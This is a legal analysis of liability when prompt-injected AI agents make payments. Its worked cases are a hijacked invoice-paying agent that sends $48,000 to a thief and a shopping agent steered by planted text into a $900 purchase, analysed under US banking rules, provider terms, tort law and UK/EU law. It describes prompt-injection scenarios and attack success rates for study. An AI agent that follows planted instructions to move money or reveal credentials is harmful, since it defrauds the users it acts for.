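### Can the company get the $48,000 back from its bank?

The bank would first argue that the company authorised the payment, since a careful clerk with the same instructions would also have paid the invoice. A court that treats the agent as the company's tool would probably also find the payment authorised, because the company used the tool to make payments. The bank would not have to refund the money even if it had ignored a warning.

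The company's best reply would be that it had given the agent narrower instructions, such as to pay only listed suppliers at their existing account numbers. A payment to a new account would then be outside the agent's actual authority, and the bank would need another reason to treat the payment as the company's.

Apparent authority would not help the bank much. The official comment to section 4A-203 explains that a bank acting on an electronic message cannot tell who sent it and does not rely on any particular person's authority. The bank would do better to rely on its security procedure under section 4A-202(b).

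That makes the agent's valid credentials important, because most security procedures check whether an order comes from the customer, and this one did come from the customer's own system. The company could cite *Patco* if the bank had flagged a large payment to a new account and done nothing about it. But if the company had turned off dual control so that the agent could work alone, the bank could cite *Choice Escrow*. Giving the agent both employees' logins would be no better, because planted text could then lead it to both submit and approve the payment.

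The company could try to use the exception in section 4A-203, and it has some support in the wording. The section concerns persons who had payment duties or gained access to the customer's systems. The agent is not a person, and the thief only wrote a false invoice and never logged in to anything. The bank would answer that the thief effectively gained access to the payment system by controlling software connected to it. The bank's reading is more convincing. The section is meant to help customers when the breach came from somewhere other than their own side, and here the planted text worked because the company's agent read it.

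The company would therefore probably have no claim against its bank. If the supplier was not at fault, the company has to pay it another $48,000 and can recover the first payment only from the thief or a third party such as an insurer.

The customer could have improved its chances by giving the bank a written list of permitted accounts. If the bank had accepted the restriction and then paid an account not on the list, section 4A-202(b) would not have protected the bank. If the agent's own instructions contained the same limit, the bank would probably have to refund the payment.

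### The bank that received the money

The company might also sue the thief's bank, particularly if the payment order named the supplier but gave the thief's account number. Judge Niemeyer's opinion in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025) suggests such a claim would usually fail.

Studco had bought steel from Olympic Steel for more than nine years. In October 2018, scammers posing as Olympic emailed Studco new bank details, and Studco sent four payments totalling $558,868.71 to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, who had answered a job advertisement and apparently believed she was handling money for estate agents. Nobody recovered any of the money, and Studco paid Olympic again.

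The credit union's software generated a warning for each deposit because Taylor's name did not match Olympic's, but no employee read the warnings before Studco's president reported the fraud. The trial judge ordered the credit union to repay Studco because reasonable routines would have revealed the mismatch.

The Fourth Circuit reversed. Under section 4A-207, the recipient's bank can rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. The credit union did not have to look for mismatches. Its software produced hundreds or thousands of mismatch warnings every day, many for trivial differences such as a missing initial, and the court thought checking them all would slow payments too much.

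Judge Wynn agreed with the result but not with the majority's view that there was no evidence of actual knowledge. Taylor had tried to wire money overseas, and the credit union had investigated her account before Studco's last two payments, which totaled more than $150,000. An employee might have seen the earlier warnings during that investigation. Judge Wynn still rejected the claim because he thought Studco could seek a refund only from its own bank, JPMorgan Chase, which could then have claimed the money from the credit union.

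The company in the invoice case can also argue under section 4A-207(c) that it doesn't have to pay its own bank for the transfer because the account number belonged to someone who was not entitled to the money. This defense fails if the bank can prove the company had notice that the recipient's bank might rely on the number alone. A signed statement to that effect in the account agreement is enough proof, so the company should check its agreement before making this argument.

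Requiring banks to compare names would probably have stopped the payments to Taylor. The actual-knowledge rule gives a bank little reason to read warnings that its software already produces. A name check would not stop every thief, though. In *Bile*, the recipient's bank confirmed that the name on the London account matched the name on the transfer.

### When the reader is software with a known weakness

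The email cases involved people, so courts could ask what a careful person would have noticed. In *Studco*, Niemeyer listed several signs that Studco's staff missed. The scammers wrote from Olysteel.net rather than Olysteel.com, their messages had odd punctuation, and a steel company in Ohio had supposedly moved its account to a local credit union in Virginia.

That approach does not work as well for an AI agent. The agent might catch a misspelled address that a tired clerk would miss, yet follow hidden text that no clerk would see. The invoice could look normal to the judge. A court may therefore have to ask whether the company was careless in giving the agent the job with so few restrictions, rather than whether the agent read the invoice carefully.

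The supplier would argue that the company knew about the risk of prompt injection before it started using the agent. The company would reply that employers also know some of their staff will fall for fake emails, yet courts do not treat hiring people as careless.

The company has a point, because a general warning should count for much less than a specific one, as with ratification. Bile's lawyer lost because he knew that someone was trying to steal that particular payment. A company is in a similar position if its agent followed planted text last week and it left the agent running with the same access.

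But the known weakness affects what counts as ordinary care. A company can reasonably expect a trained clerk to question a strange change of bank details most of the time. It has less reason to expect this of an agent when the document that changes the details may also contain instructions to the agent. The company can prevent the loss at little cost by not letting the agent change a supplier's bank details. That probably makes it the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply. A company that leaves out such a simple control would have a hard time blaming its supplier.

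The weakness might also help the company in a dispute with its bank. Whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable depends partly on what the bank knows about the customer. A procedure that only checks an AI agent's login does little to detect a hijacking. If the bank knew that an agent sent the customer's payment orders, the customer could argue that the bank should have offered something better, such as having an employee approve new payees through a separate channel. This argument could help a company that gave its agent narrow instructions and whose bank offered only a password, but it would not help if the payment was authorised or the company had refused the extra check.

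## When does a consumer get the money back from a bank or card issuer?

The company in the invoice case probably cannot recover its $48,000 from its bank, but consumers have stronger rights. In the US, Regulation Z limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use of a credit card. Regulation E does the same for debit cards and electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account.

The two regulations define an unauthorised payment differently, and their drafters were thinking of people who use other people's cards. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, concludes that it is unclear how either definition applies to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions or has been compromised.

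### Credit cards

Under section 1026.12(b) of Regulation Z, a credit card purchase is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder made it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit from it. The cardholder then owes at most $50. Under the official commentary, the cardholder owes nothing for an unauthorised online order placed with only the details printed on the card, because the issuer has provided no way to identify the user. The kettle buyer therefore owes the issuer the full $900 if the purchase was authorised and nothing if it was not, and the issuer has to prove that it was authorised.

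A buyer who keeps the espresso machine has received a benefit and cannot call the purchase unauthorised, but one who returns it unopened has a good argument that there was no benefit. Even a small benefit can defeat a claim. The Consumer Bankers Association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a Connecticut case in which a cardholder could not claim unauthorised use because they had received $25 a month for letting someone else use the account.

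Courts have given little weight to private spending limits. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. He had also asked American Express in writing not to let the account go above $1,000. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder liable because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. The facts are close to those of the shopping case, except that no outsider had deceived the associate.

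The leading decision is *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). PHH leased a jet to Towers and issued the company a credit card for fuel and similar expenses. Towers let the jet's chief pilot use the card for its executives' flights, but the pilot also charged about $89,000 for charter flights that another company had agreed to pay for. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied ordinary agency law to the question of authority and held that Towers had to pay because the pilot had apparent authority. The court distinguished cardholders who hand over a card voluntarily from those who lose it to a thief.

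This distinction could help a merchant with a guest checkout, because it suggests that giving the agent the card may be enough to create apparent authority. But the fuel sellers dealt with the jet's pilot, while an online merchant may see only a card number.

The official commentary now makes a cardholder liable if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the cardholder gave them, until the cardholder tells the issuer that this person may no longer use the card. In *Towers*, the court had held that telling the issuer made no difference.

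The kettle buyer's best argument comes from another comment, which treats a purchase as unauthorised if someone obtained the card, or otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud. A stranger caused the espresso purchase by deception. The issuer would answer that the agent initiated it while running the buyer's errand, and that the stranger only influenced which product it chose. That answer is fairly strong here, but it would be much weaker if the planted text had made the agent start a purchase when nobody had asked it to shop.

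### Unread card statements

A cardholder's carelessness can also create apparent authority. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an office assistant fraudulently obtained cards in her own name on her employer's accounts and charged more than $250,000. American Express sent more than two dozen monthly statements that listed her charges separately. She paid the bills with forged cheques, and nobody else noticed for over a year.

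The Second Circuit protected the employer against charges made before he had a reasonable chance to examine the first statement. After that, his failure to examine the statements gave the assistant apparent authority to keep using the cards. The court thought a cardholder was better placed than the issuer to spot charges that did not belong.

The D.C. Circuit took a narrower view in *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004), holding that repeatedly paying the bill in full creates apparent authority, but failing to read a statement does not do so alone.

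Both decisions matter if a hijacked agent buys something every week and the cardholder has set up automatic payments, though neither affects the first injected purchase. By the third or fourth month, the issuer could argue that the cardholder had accepted the agent's spending, even if no human had looked at a bill. This resembles the ratification argument against companies that pay unread invoices, except that the issuer does not have to prove that the cardholder knew anything.

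### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E at first appears more favourable to the consumer. Under section 1005.2(m), a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. Apparent authority is irrelevant, so the buyer's $100 limit counts even though the merchant did not know about it.

An exclusion removes much of this protection. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who initiated it an access device, such as a card or password, and had not yet told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the official commentary, for example, the consumer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given.

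If a transfer is unauthorised, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it:

- The consumer owes up to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it.
- They owe up to $500 if they miss that deadline but report within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the transfer.
- There is no limit for transfers made after those 60 days and before the report, if an earlier report would have prevented them.

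The $50 and $500 amounts apply when an access device, such as a card or password, is lost or stolen. If the attacker never had the card or password, a consumer who reports within 60 days of the statement being sent should owe nothing. Suppose a hijacked agent makes an unauthorised payment every week, and the first appears on a statement sent on April 1. A consumer who reports the payments in mid-July could have to bear those made from June onwards, but not the earlier ones.

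Carelessness does not otherwise increase the consumer's share of the loss. Under the commentary, even writing a PIN on a debit card does not increase it. A bank therefore cannot refuse to refund an unauthorised transfer on the grounds that the consumer should have known about prompt injection or given the agent a lower spending cap. As with credit cards, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

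### Who initiated the payment?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so a consumer who gives an AI agent access to an account has not furnished access to a person. That alone does not entitle the consumer to a refund, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. A court therefore has to decide which person initiated the payment.

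The consumer could bear the loss. If the AI agent is treated as a tool, the consumer made the payment using software, so the bank has nothing to refund.

A court could treat the provider as the person who made the transfer, particularly if the agent runs on the provider's servers and the provider stores the card details. A company is a person under the regulation, and the consumer gave it access, so the exclusion would apply and the consumer would bear the loss. This argument is weaker for an agent that runs on the consumer's own computer, because the provider may never have received the card or password.

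A court could instead find that the attacker initiated the transfer, without authority and without having received access from the consumer. The bank would then have to refund the payment. The consumer could cite a comment to Regulation E under which a withdrawal counts as unauthorised if a robber forces the consumer to make it, even though the consumer presses the buttons. The bank would reply that prompt injection involves trickery rather than force, and that consumers who are tricked into sending money themselves usually have no right to a refund under Regulation E.

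A related comment covers access devices obtained from the consumer through fraud. If planted text makes the agent reveal the consumer's bank password and the attacker logs in with it, the consumer should get a refund. If the same text makes the agent send the money itself, the attacker has not obtained an access device, so the comment does not clearly apply. It seems odd for the consumer's protection to depend on the attacker's choice of method, since the consumer did the same thing in both cases.

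In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for both regulations, published answers to common questions that supported consumers whom fraudsters had tricked into sharing their login details. These answers never bound the courts, and in May 2025 the agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents. But the comment on fraud is part of the official interpretation of Regulation E, and the Consumer Bankers Association cited it as current in January 2026.

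Regulators have offered little help with AI agents. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding such agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach.

The Consumer Bankers Association warned that consumers may be liable for costly mistakes by their agents. But in the same month Lande (2026), a lawyer at Dickinson Bradshaw, warned in *New Reg E Liability* that purchases by AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. Both could be right about different payments. The exclusion fits quite well when an agent misunderstands its user, as the family member in the commentary might, but less well when an outsider started the payment and chose where the money went.

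### What the banks' new terms provide

In November 2026, Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online banking agreement. Citi warns customers against using such agents, and if a customer gives one access anyway, Citi will consider everything the agent does "authorized by You". The same applies if the login details later leak and another person or agent uses them. Citi says it has no duty to investigate, even if the agent's actions conflict with the customer's prompts. The customer is also responsible for actions that exceed the agent's authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".

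PNC and Citizens have joined JPMorgan and Bank of America in making similar changes to their terms, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also presents the changes as a warning about agents' mistakes.

Wells Fargo's customer notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder than Citi's terms. From November 24, requests made through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the customer must manage the tool's access. The bank also reserves the right to block such tools.

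The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already took a similar approach to people. Under it, a customer authorises every transaction by anyone they have let into the account, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. The rule applies until the customer has told the bank to end the person's access and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act. A customer who disconnects a hijacked agent should therefore also change the password, tell the bank and keep a record of the message, since deleting the app does not prove to the bank when access ended.

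These online banking terms matter less in the shopping case because Citi's new section applies to agents that use its website or mobile app, and the kettle buyer's agent entered a card number at a merchant's checkout. The card agreement governs that purchase. The credit card agreement from Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, makes customers responsible for use by anyone they permit to use the account and requires them to notify the bank if they want that person to stop.

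### Can a bank contract out of the refund?

Under 15 USC 1693l, part of the statute behind Regulation E, an agreement with a consumer can add to the rights the statute gives but cannot waive them. The official commentary also bars agreements that make a consumer bear more of the loss from an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows.

So a transfer does not become authorised because Citi declares that it will consider it so. The clause on leaked credentials is the most vulnerable to challenge. Suppose a consumer gives an agent their password, and a thief steals it from the provider and empties the account. The consumer did not furnish the thief with access or authorise the transfer. The bank could argue that the consumer caused the leak by sharing the password, but carelessness is not a ground for refusing the refund. In its 2021 answers, the CFPB addressed almost the same point, saying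 that a bank could not rely on an agreement that removed the protection from consumers who had shared account information with a third party.

The clause on agents that exceed their authority is safer for the bank. If the exclusion for furnished access covers AI agents, the consumer would be liable even without the clause, so it waives none of the consumer's rights. If the exclusion does not cover them, the clause cannot make the consumer liable. Either way, the contract does little to settle whether the exclusion applies, which is what matters in a hijacking.

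The reservation about applicable law makes Citi's wording easier to defend, but it may not help a customer who reads that everything the agent does is authorised and never asks for a refund. The reservation also appears only in the sentence about errors and excess of authority, not in the one about leaked credentials.

15 USC 1643 similarly limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use of a credit card. Issuers may agree different terms with a business that has cards for ten or more employees, but individual employees keep the protection.

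Citi's new section also covers sole proprietors and some small businesses. Regulation E does not protect their business accounts, so they have to rely on Article 4A, which restricts agreements that change its rules on unauthorised payment orders. A small company could therefore challenge the clause, but its own agent would have passed the bank's security checks, as in the invoice case.

### Why the banks are resisting outside agents

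Banks say they are protecting customers. On October 13, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that giving outside agents unrestricted access would expose both customers and the bank to unacceptable risks (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). JPMorgan Chase's website *Terms of Use* already treat the use of AI agents designed to get around the bank's restrictions as unauthorised entry.

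Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and plans to keep its restrictions on AI agents while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. The bank also worries that customers could be unable to trace money an agent has moved. CBS News reports in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that banks have already detected agents inside customers' accounts.

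Banks can reasonably complain that they have few ways to recognise a hijacking when they did not choose the agent, cannot inspect it and see only a valid login. A consumer who ignores a clear warning and hands over a password has contributed to the risk.

But banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu notes that banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would benefit many customers at the banks' expense. Citi's terms also exempt the AI tools it offers through its own website and app, so customers face the harsher terms only if they choose a competitor's agent. Citi can test and restrict its own tools, which justifies treating them somewhat differently, but not making the customer bear the loss when a thief uses a leaked password.

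PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks are unfairly trying to shift liability for AI agents through these terms. US law prohibits unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by large banks, so a term could get a bank into trouble with regulators even if no court had enforced it against a customer. There is no public finding against any of the banks so far.

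### When the merchant pays for the refund

A card issuer that credits the consumer can often recover the money through a chargeback. Under the card networks' rules, the issuer reverses the payment through the merchant's bank, which then takes the money from the merchant. When a cardholder disputes an online purchase as fraud, the merchant usually bears the loss unless the issuer had verified the buyer through an approved authentication procedure.

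In the shopping case, a successful chargeback would take $900 from an honest merchant that had already shipped the machine. The merchant could contest it with the login record, the delivery address and earlier orders. These records are good evidence that the card was not stolen, but they do not rule out a hijacked agent. The card networks designed their dispute categories for theft and dissatisfied shoppers, and an injected order does not clearly belong in either category.

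A chargeback also does not decide whether the sale was binding. A merchant that loses one could still sue the buyer for the price, arguing that the agent had apparent authority. Few merchants would sue over $900, so the network's decision will usually be final in practice.

The major US card networks go further than the law by promising cardholders no liability for unauthorised transactions, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. This removes the $50 or $500 that a debit card user might otherwise owe. It does not settle whether a purchase an agent makes on injected instructions counts as unauthorised.

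American Express offers protection for purchases made by AI agents. This can help consumers because it may cover purchases that the law treats as authorised. Whether it covers a hijacking depends on the wording, since a promise to cover an agent's errors might not cover an agent that correctly followed a stranger's instructions.

Consumers could lose these protections without noticing. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to send payments through newer systems, including cryptocurrency-based ones, because merchants pay lower fees there. Those systems may not offer chargebacks, and how far Regulation E covers them is uncertain. An agent told to find the lowest price might therefore save the buyer a few dollars by giving up the right to a refund. The association's members earn fees from cards, so they have a financial interest in making this argument, but the Grok transfer was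 irreversible.

### Unauthorised payments in the UK and EU

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form and by the procedure agreed with their bank. If a payment was not authorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. After a theft or similar misuse, the payer bears at most £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The burden of proof is on the bank, and a record showing that someone used the right password is not necessarily enough.

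A consumer who gave someone access to their account does not automatically lose the right to a refund for payments that person makes. A bank would instead argue that the agent consented on the consumer's behalf, or that the consumer was grossly negligent in handing over the password. The second argument seems weak if the agent is a popular product that the consumer used as its maker intended, and stronger if the bank had specifically warned against such use.

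European rules also make some hijackings harder. For many online payments, the payer has to confirm their identity in two ways and approve a specific amount and payee. A kettle buyer who sees a request for €900 on their phone can refuse it. A buyer who approves it without reading it has probably consented, and so may a buyer who has given the agent the means to approve payments on its own. In the UK, a consumer deceived into making a bank transfer may have a separate right to reimbursement.

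If a licensed payment company starts an unauthorised payment from the consumer's bank account, the bank must still refund the consumer first. It can then recover the money from that company if the company was responsible. A provider whose agent starts such payments may need this kind of licence, which would let the bank claim from the provider.

For UK credit cards, section 83 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 protects a cardholder from losses caused by another person who was not acting as the cardholder's agent and whom the law does not treat as one. A court would therefore have to apply agency law, as it would under Regulation Z.

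### The espresso machine by credit card and by debit card

Suppose the kettle buyer lives in the US, reports the $900 purchase promptly and returns the machine unopened, and so receives no benefit from it. The merchant refuses to refund the money. Whether the bank or card issuer must refund it instead depends mainly on whom a court considers responsible for initiating the purchase.

| Who initiated the purchase? | Credit card | Debit card |
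|---|---|---|
| The buyer, using the agent as a tool | The buyer owes the $900. | The bank does not have to refund it. |
| The provider, using access the buyer gave it | The buyer owes the $900 if there was apparent authority, which *Towers* makes likely. | The bank does not have to refund it, because the buyer furnished the access and had not withdrawn it. |
| The attacker, through the planted text | The buyer owes nothing. | The bank has to refund the full $900. |

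The buyer will probably lose with either card, because the agent was still carrying out the buyer's task when it chose the wrong product. The debit card claim is slightly stronger in theory if the agent runs on the buyer's own computer, because the buyer may not have furnished access to any other person. A bank would still argue that the buyer initiated the payment.

The credit card is still the safer choice. The buyer can dispute the charge in writing within 60 days after the issuer sends the bill, and can withhold the $900 while the issuer investigates. With a debit card, the money has already left the account, although the bank generally has to restore it provisionally if it needs more than ten business days to investigate.

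Regulation Z also lets a cardholder withhold payment from the issuer over some claims against the merchant, after first trying to resolve the dispute with the merchant. This could help if the merchant planted the injected instructions in its own listing. The right generally applies only if the purchase took place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address, and the location of an online purchase can be disputed. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards.

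The buyer would have a much stronger claim if text planted in an email had made the agent buy a $900 gift card for a stranger while the buyer was asleep. The attacker would have chosen the purchase and benefited from it, and it would not have been part of any task the buyer gave the agent. A bank could still point out that the buyer gave the agent access, but a court would have a good reason to treat the attacker as the person who initiated the payment and to order a refund with either card.

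## Can the loser recover from the agent's provider or an insurer?

The kettle buyer who owes $900 and gets no refund from the card issuer will next try to recover the money from the agent's provider. So will the company that sent $48,000 to a thief and still owes its supplier. Providers are obvious targets because they have money and designed the agents knowing about prompt injection. But their contracts put most of the risk on users, and US tort law seldom compensates people who have lost only money.

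### What providers' contracts offer

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, tell users of its agents: "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." Users must also set appropriate limits, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* makes users responsible for what the Gemini agent does in their browser, including "mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". For businesses, Google's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service* make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising its agents and for all their actions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions".

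These clauses do not mention purchases caused by an outsider, so the kettle buyer could argue that the agent bought the espresso machine on the attacker's behalf. Anthropic defines actions as things its services do on the user's behalf based on the user's "Inputs", and the buyer did not write the planted text. But under the same terms, inputs may include third-party content. Courts often read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, so the buyer might win this point. The buyer would still need to identify a promise that the provider broke.

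The providers' consumer contracts promise almost nothing about security. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) offer its services "as is" and do not warrant that content will be secure. Anthropic also disclaims warranties. OpenAI's *Business terms* give business customers a little more, committing OpenAI to a security programme designed to protect its services. A company whose agent was hijacked would struggle to show that OpenAI breached that commitment, since the attacker never broke into OpenAI's systems.

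Even a user who proved a breach would recover little. OpenAI caps its total liability at the greater of $100 and the fees the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's cap works the same way but counts only six months of fees. A kettle buyer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

OpenAI also requires individual arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions. One weakness in an agent could cost thousands of users a few hundred dollars each, and few of them would bring a claim alone. They can still use small claims court, which is probably the kettle buyer's most practical option.

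Under Anthropic's terms, customers agree to cover the company's losses from claims related to their use of the service. If the espresso merchant sued Anthropic, the company could therefore ask the kettle buyer to pay. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, only businesses and organisations agree to this.

Courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that terms putting all responsibility on users could be unconscionable, meaning too one-sided to enforce. California law, which governs OpenAI's consumer terms, does not let a company contract out of liability for fraud or wilful injury. The paper also notes that a provider's terms cannot remove a consumer's right to undo a purchase under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's error rule. That right could release the consumer from the sale, but it does not make the provider pay.

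### Is the provider an agent or a "shadow principal"?

The company that runs the software can be a legal agent, although the software itself cannot. Stanford Law School suggests that a court could treat the provider as the customer's agent. The provider could then owe the kettle buyer $800, as a human assistant might.

A case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, gives a little support for treating the provider as the customer's agent. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday's tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it. Allowing those claims to proceed is far from holding a provider liable for money its own customer lost. A provider will also argue that it agreed only to supply software, not to act for the customer. The customer's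 argument is stronger if the provider stores the card details and places the orders from its own servers.

The argument could backfire with a debit card, because it would help the bank show that the consumer gave a person access to the account.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, thinks agency law doesn't account for developers' real role. Lee calls them "shadow principals" because they have a persistent but largely hidden influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may reflect. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an agent's behaviour, whereas agency law is designed for one principal and one agent.

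Default settings are one example of this influence. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that in one version of its browser agent, Claude normally screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval. Users can choose to approve every action, but many will keep the default. If planted text then causes a purchase, both Anthropic and the user have helped decide how freely the agent could act.

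Lee's argument is a good reason not to treat the provider as a bystander, but it is less helpful to a judge deciding how much of the $900 the provider owes. Lee would adapt existing agency law to deal with shadow principals, though no court appears to have done so for an injected purchase.

### Why tort law seldom covers lost money

The person who bears the loss can bring a negligence claim even if the provider promised nothing. They have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the loss. Duty is usually the main obstacle because of the economic loss rule, under which a person who carelessly causes only financial loss is generally not liable in tort. The rule would generally bar a claim by the kettle buyer, who lost only money, but a homeowner could claim for water damage if a hijacked agent turned off the heating and the pipes burst.

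One purpose of the rule is to stop people from using tort law to escape a contract they agreed to. That is a serious problem for the kettle buyer and the company in the invoice case, because both accepted the provider's terms. The merchant, the supplier and the banks did not accept those terms, but their claims raise a different concern, that one careless act can cause financial losses to an unlimited number of strangers.

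Courts have disagreed about whether a company whose card data is stolen can be liable to banks it has no direct contract with. In *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems* (2013), hackers broke into a payment processor's systems, and banks had to replace cards and refund their customers. The Fifth Circuit, applying New Jersey law, let the banks' negligence claim proceed because the processor could foresee which banks would lose money and the banks might otherwise have had no remedy. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), the Seventh Circuit rejected similar claims against a grocery chain under Illinois and Missouri law, largely because the card networks' contracts already dealt with such losses.

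A bank that refunds the user of a hijacked agent could cite *Heartland* against the provider, especially if no contract connects the two companies. A court seems less likely to accept that argument from users who have agreed to a liability cap.

The economic loss rule usually does not protect a provider that lies. A user who relied on an advertisement calling an agent immune to prompt injection could sue for misrepresentation. But Anthropic tells users that the risk "is not zero", and Google warns that its safeguards do not guarantee protection.

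### How a known weakness affects negligence

If a claimant gets past the economic loss rule, the provider will struggle to deny that it foresaw the attack. When Anthropic began testing its browser agent in 2025, it warned that prompt injection could cause AIs to "make financial transactions", according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Its safeguards had by then cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic now reports a rate below 0.08% in internal tests with Claude Opus 4.8, though the earlier tests may have used different attacks.

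It is also harder to blame the attacker alone if the attack was foreseeable. A crime does not usually excuse a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against it. For example, a storage company that leaves its doors unlocked cannot escape liability by blaming the thief.

But a publicly known weakness helps the provider too. If nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, supplying an agent that an outsider can hijack is not careless in itself. The provider can also rely on its warnings. Anthropic strongly advises against using its browser agent to manage financial accounts, so a company that used it to pay invoices anyway would have a weak claim.

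The kettle buyer was only shopping. Anthropic advises users to avoid sites with user-generated content from unknown sources, but following that advice would rule out most shops that publish customer reviews. A warning should count for much less if people cannot follow it while using the product for an ordinary purpose.

The buyer would have a stronger case against the controls around the model than against the model's susceptibility to planted text. In a US design defect case, the claimant often has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* describes an agent designed to ask for confirmation before making purchases. If a rival's agent turned a $100 request into a $900 order without asking, the buyer could argue that a confirmation screen would have prevented the loss at little cost. A buyer who saw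 such a screen and approved the order would have a much weaker claim.

### Can providers foresee how people will use their agents?

How much the provider's care matters depends partly on whether the agent is a product or a service. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that US courts usually apply strict liability to defective products, so the maker can be liable even if it was careful. They usually apply negligence to services. Software has features of both, and Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous.

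They apply the principal-agent relationship to each stage of delegation. A principal can be liable to third parties for negligent selection if it carelessly chooses an unsuitable agent, and for negligent supervision if it fails to monitor the agent. The supervision required depends on the risk, so they would expect more for an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials than for one that books a holiday. By that standard, the company in the invoice case should have watched its payables agent more closely than the kettle buyer had to watch a shopping agent.

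But users may be unable to recognise a defect in an agent, or to fix one they do recognise. Gabison and Xian note that strict liability for providers would therefore fit the idea of putting losses on the least-cost avoider. Strict liability is more promising for physical injuries than for a payment made on injected instructions, because the economic loss rule also limits product liability claims.

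Providers object that they cannot estimate the risk they would be taking on because they cannot anticipate how users will deploy their AI. This is a fair point about some systems. xAI, for instance, may not have expected another company's bot to treat Grok's posts as payment orders. The objection is much weaker for a provider that sells a shopping agent with a built-in way to pay, since an unwanted purchase is one of the most obvious ways such an agent can fail.

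Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users should divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have clarified who would be liable without one. Providers already allocate the risk in their contracts without that clarification, and consumers cannot negotiate the terms.

### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm, according to Baker McKenzie. This applies to deployers as well as providers.

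AB 316 may make little difference after a hijacking, because the provider would blame the attacker rather than the model. The law still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a provider can argue that the planted text was an intervening cause it could not have foreseen, or that the user ignored its warnings. The law also does not create a duty of care, so the economic loss rule still applies.

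Suppose the kettle buyer has lost the full $900 and overcomes that rule, and a California court finds the attacker, the provider and the buyer all at fault. If the buyer's share is 10%, the provider may have to pay the other $810, because California generally lets a claimant collect all remaining financial damages from any one wrongdoer. But Anthropic's liability cap expressly covers negligence. If Anthropic supplied the agent and the cap is enforceable, a buyer who pays $20 a month would get only $120.

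### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts must consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is defective. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability in its terms or reduce it because an attacker also contributed to the damage.

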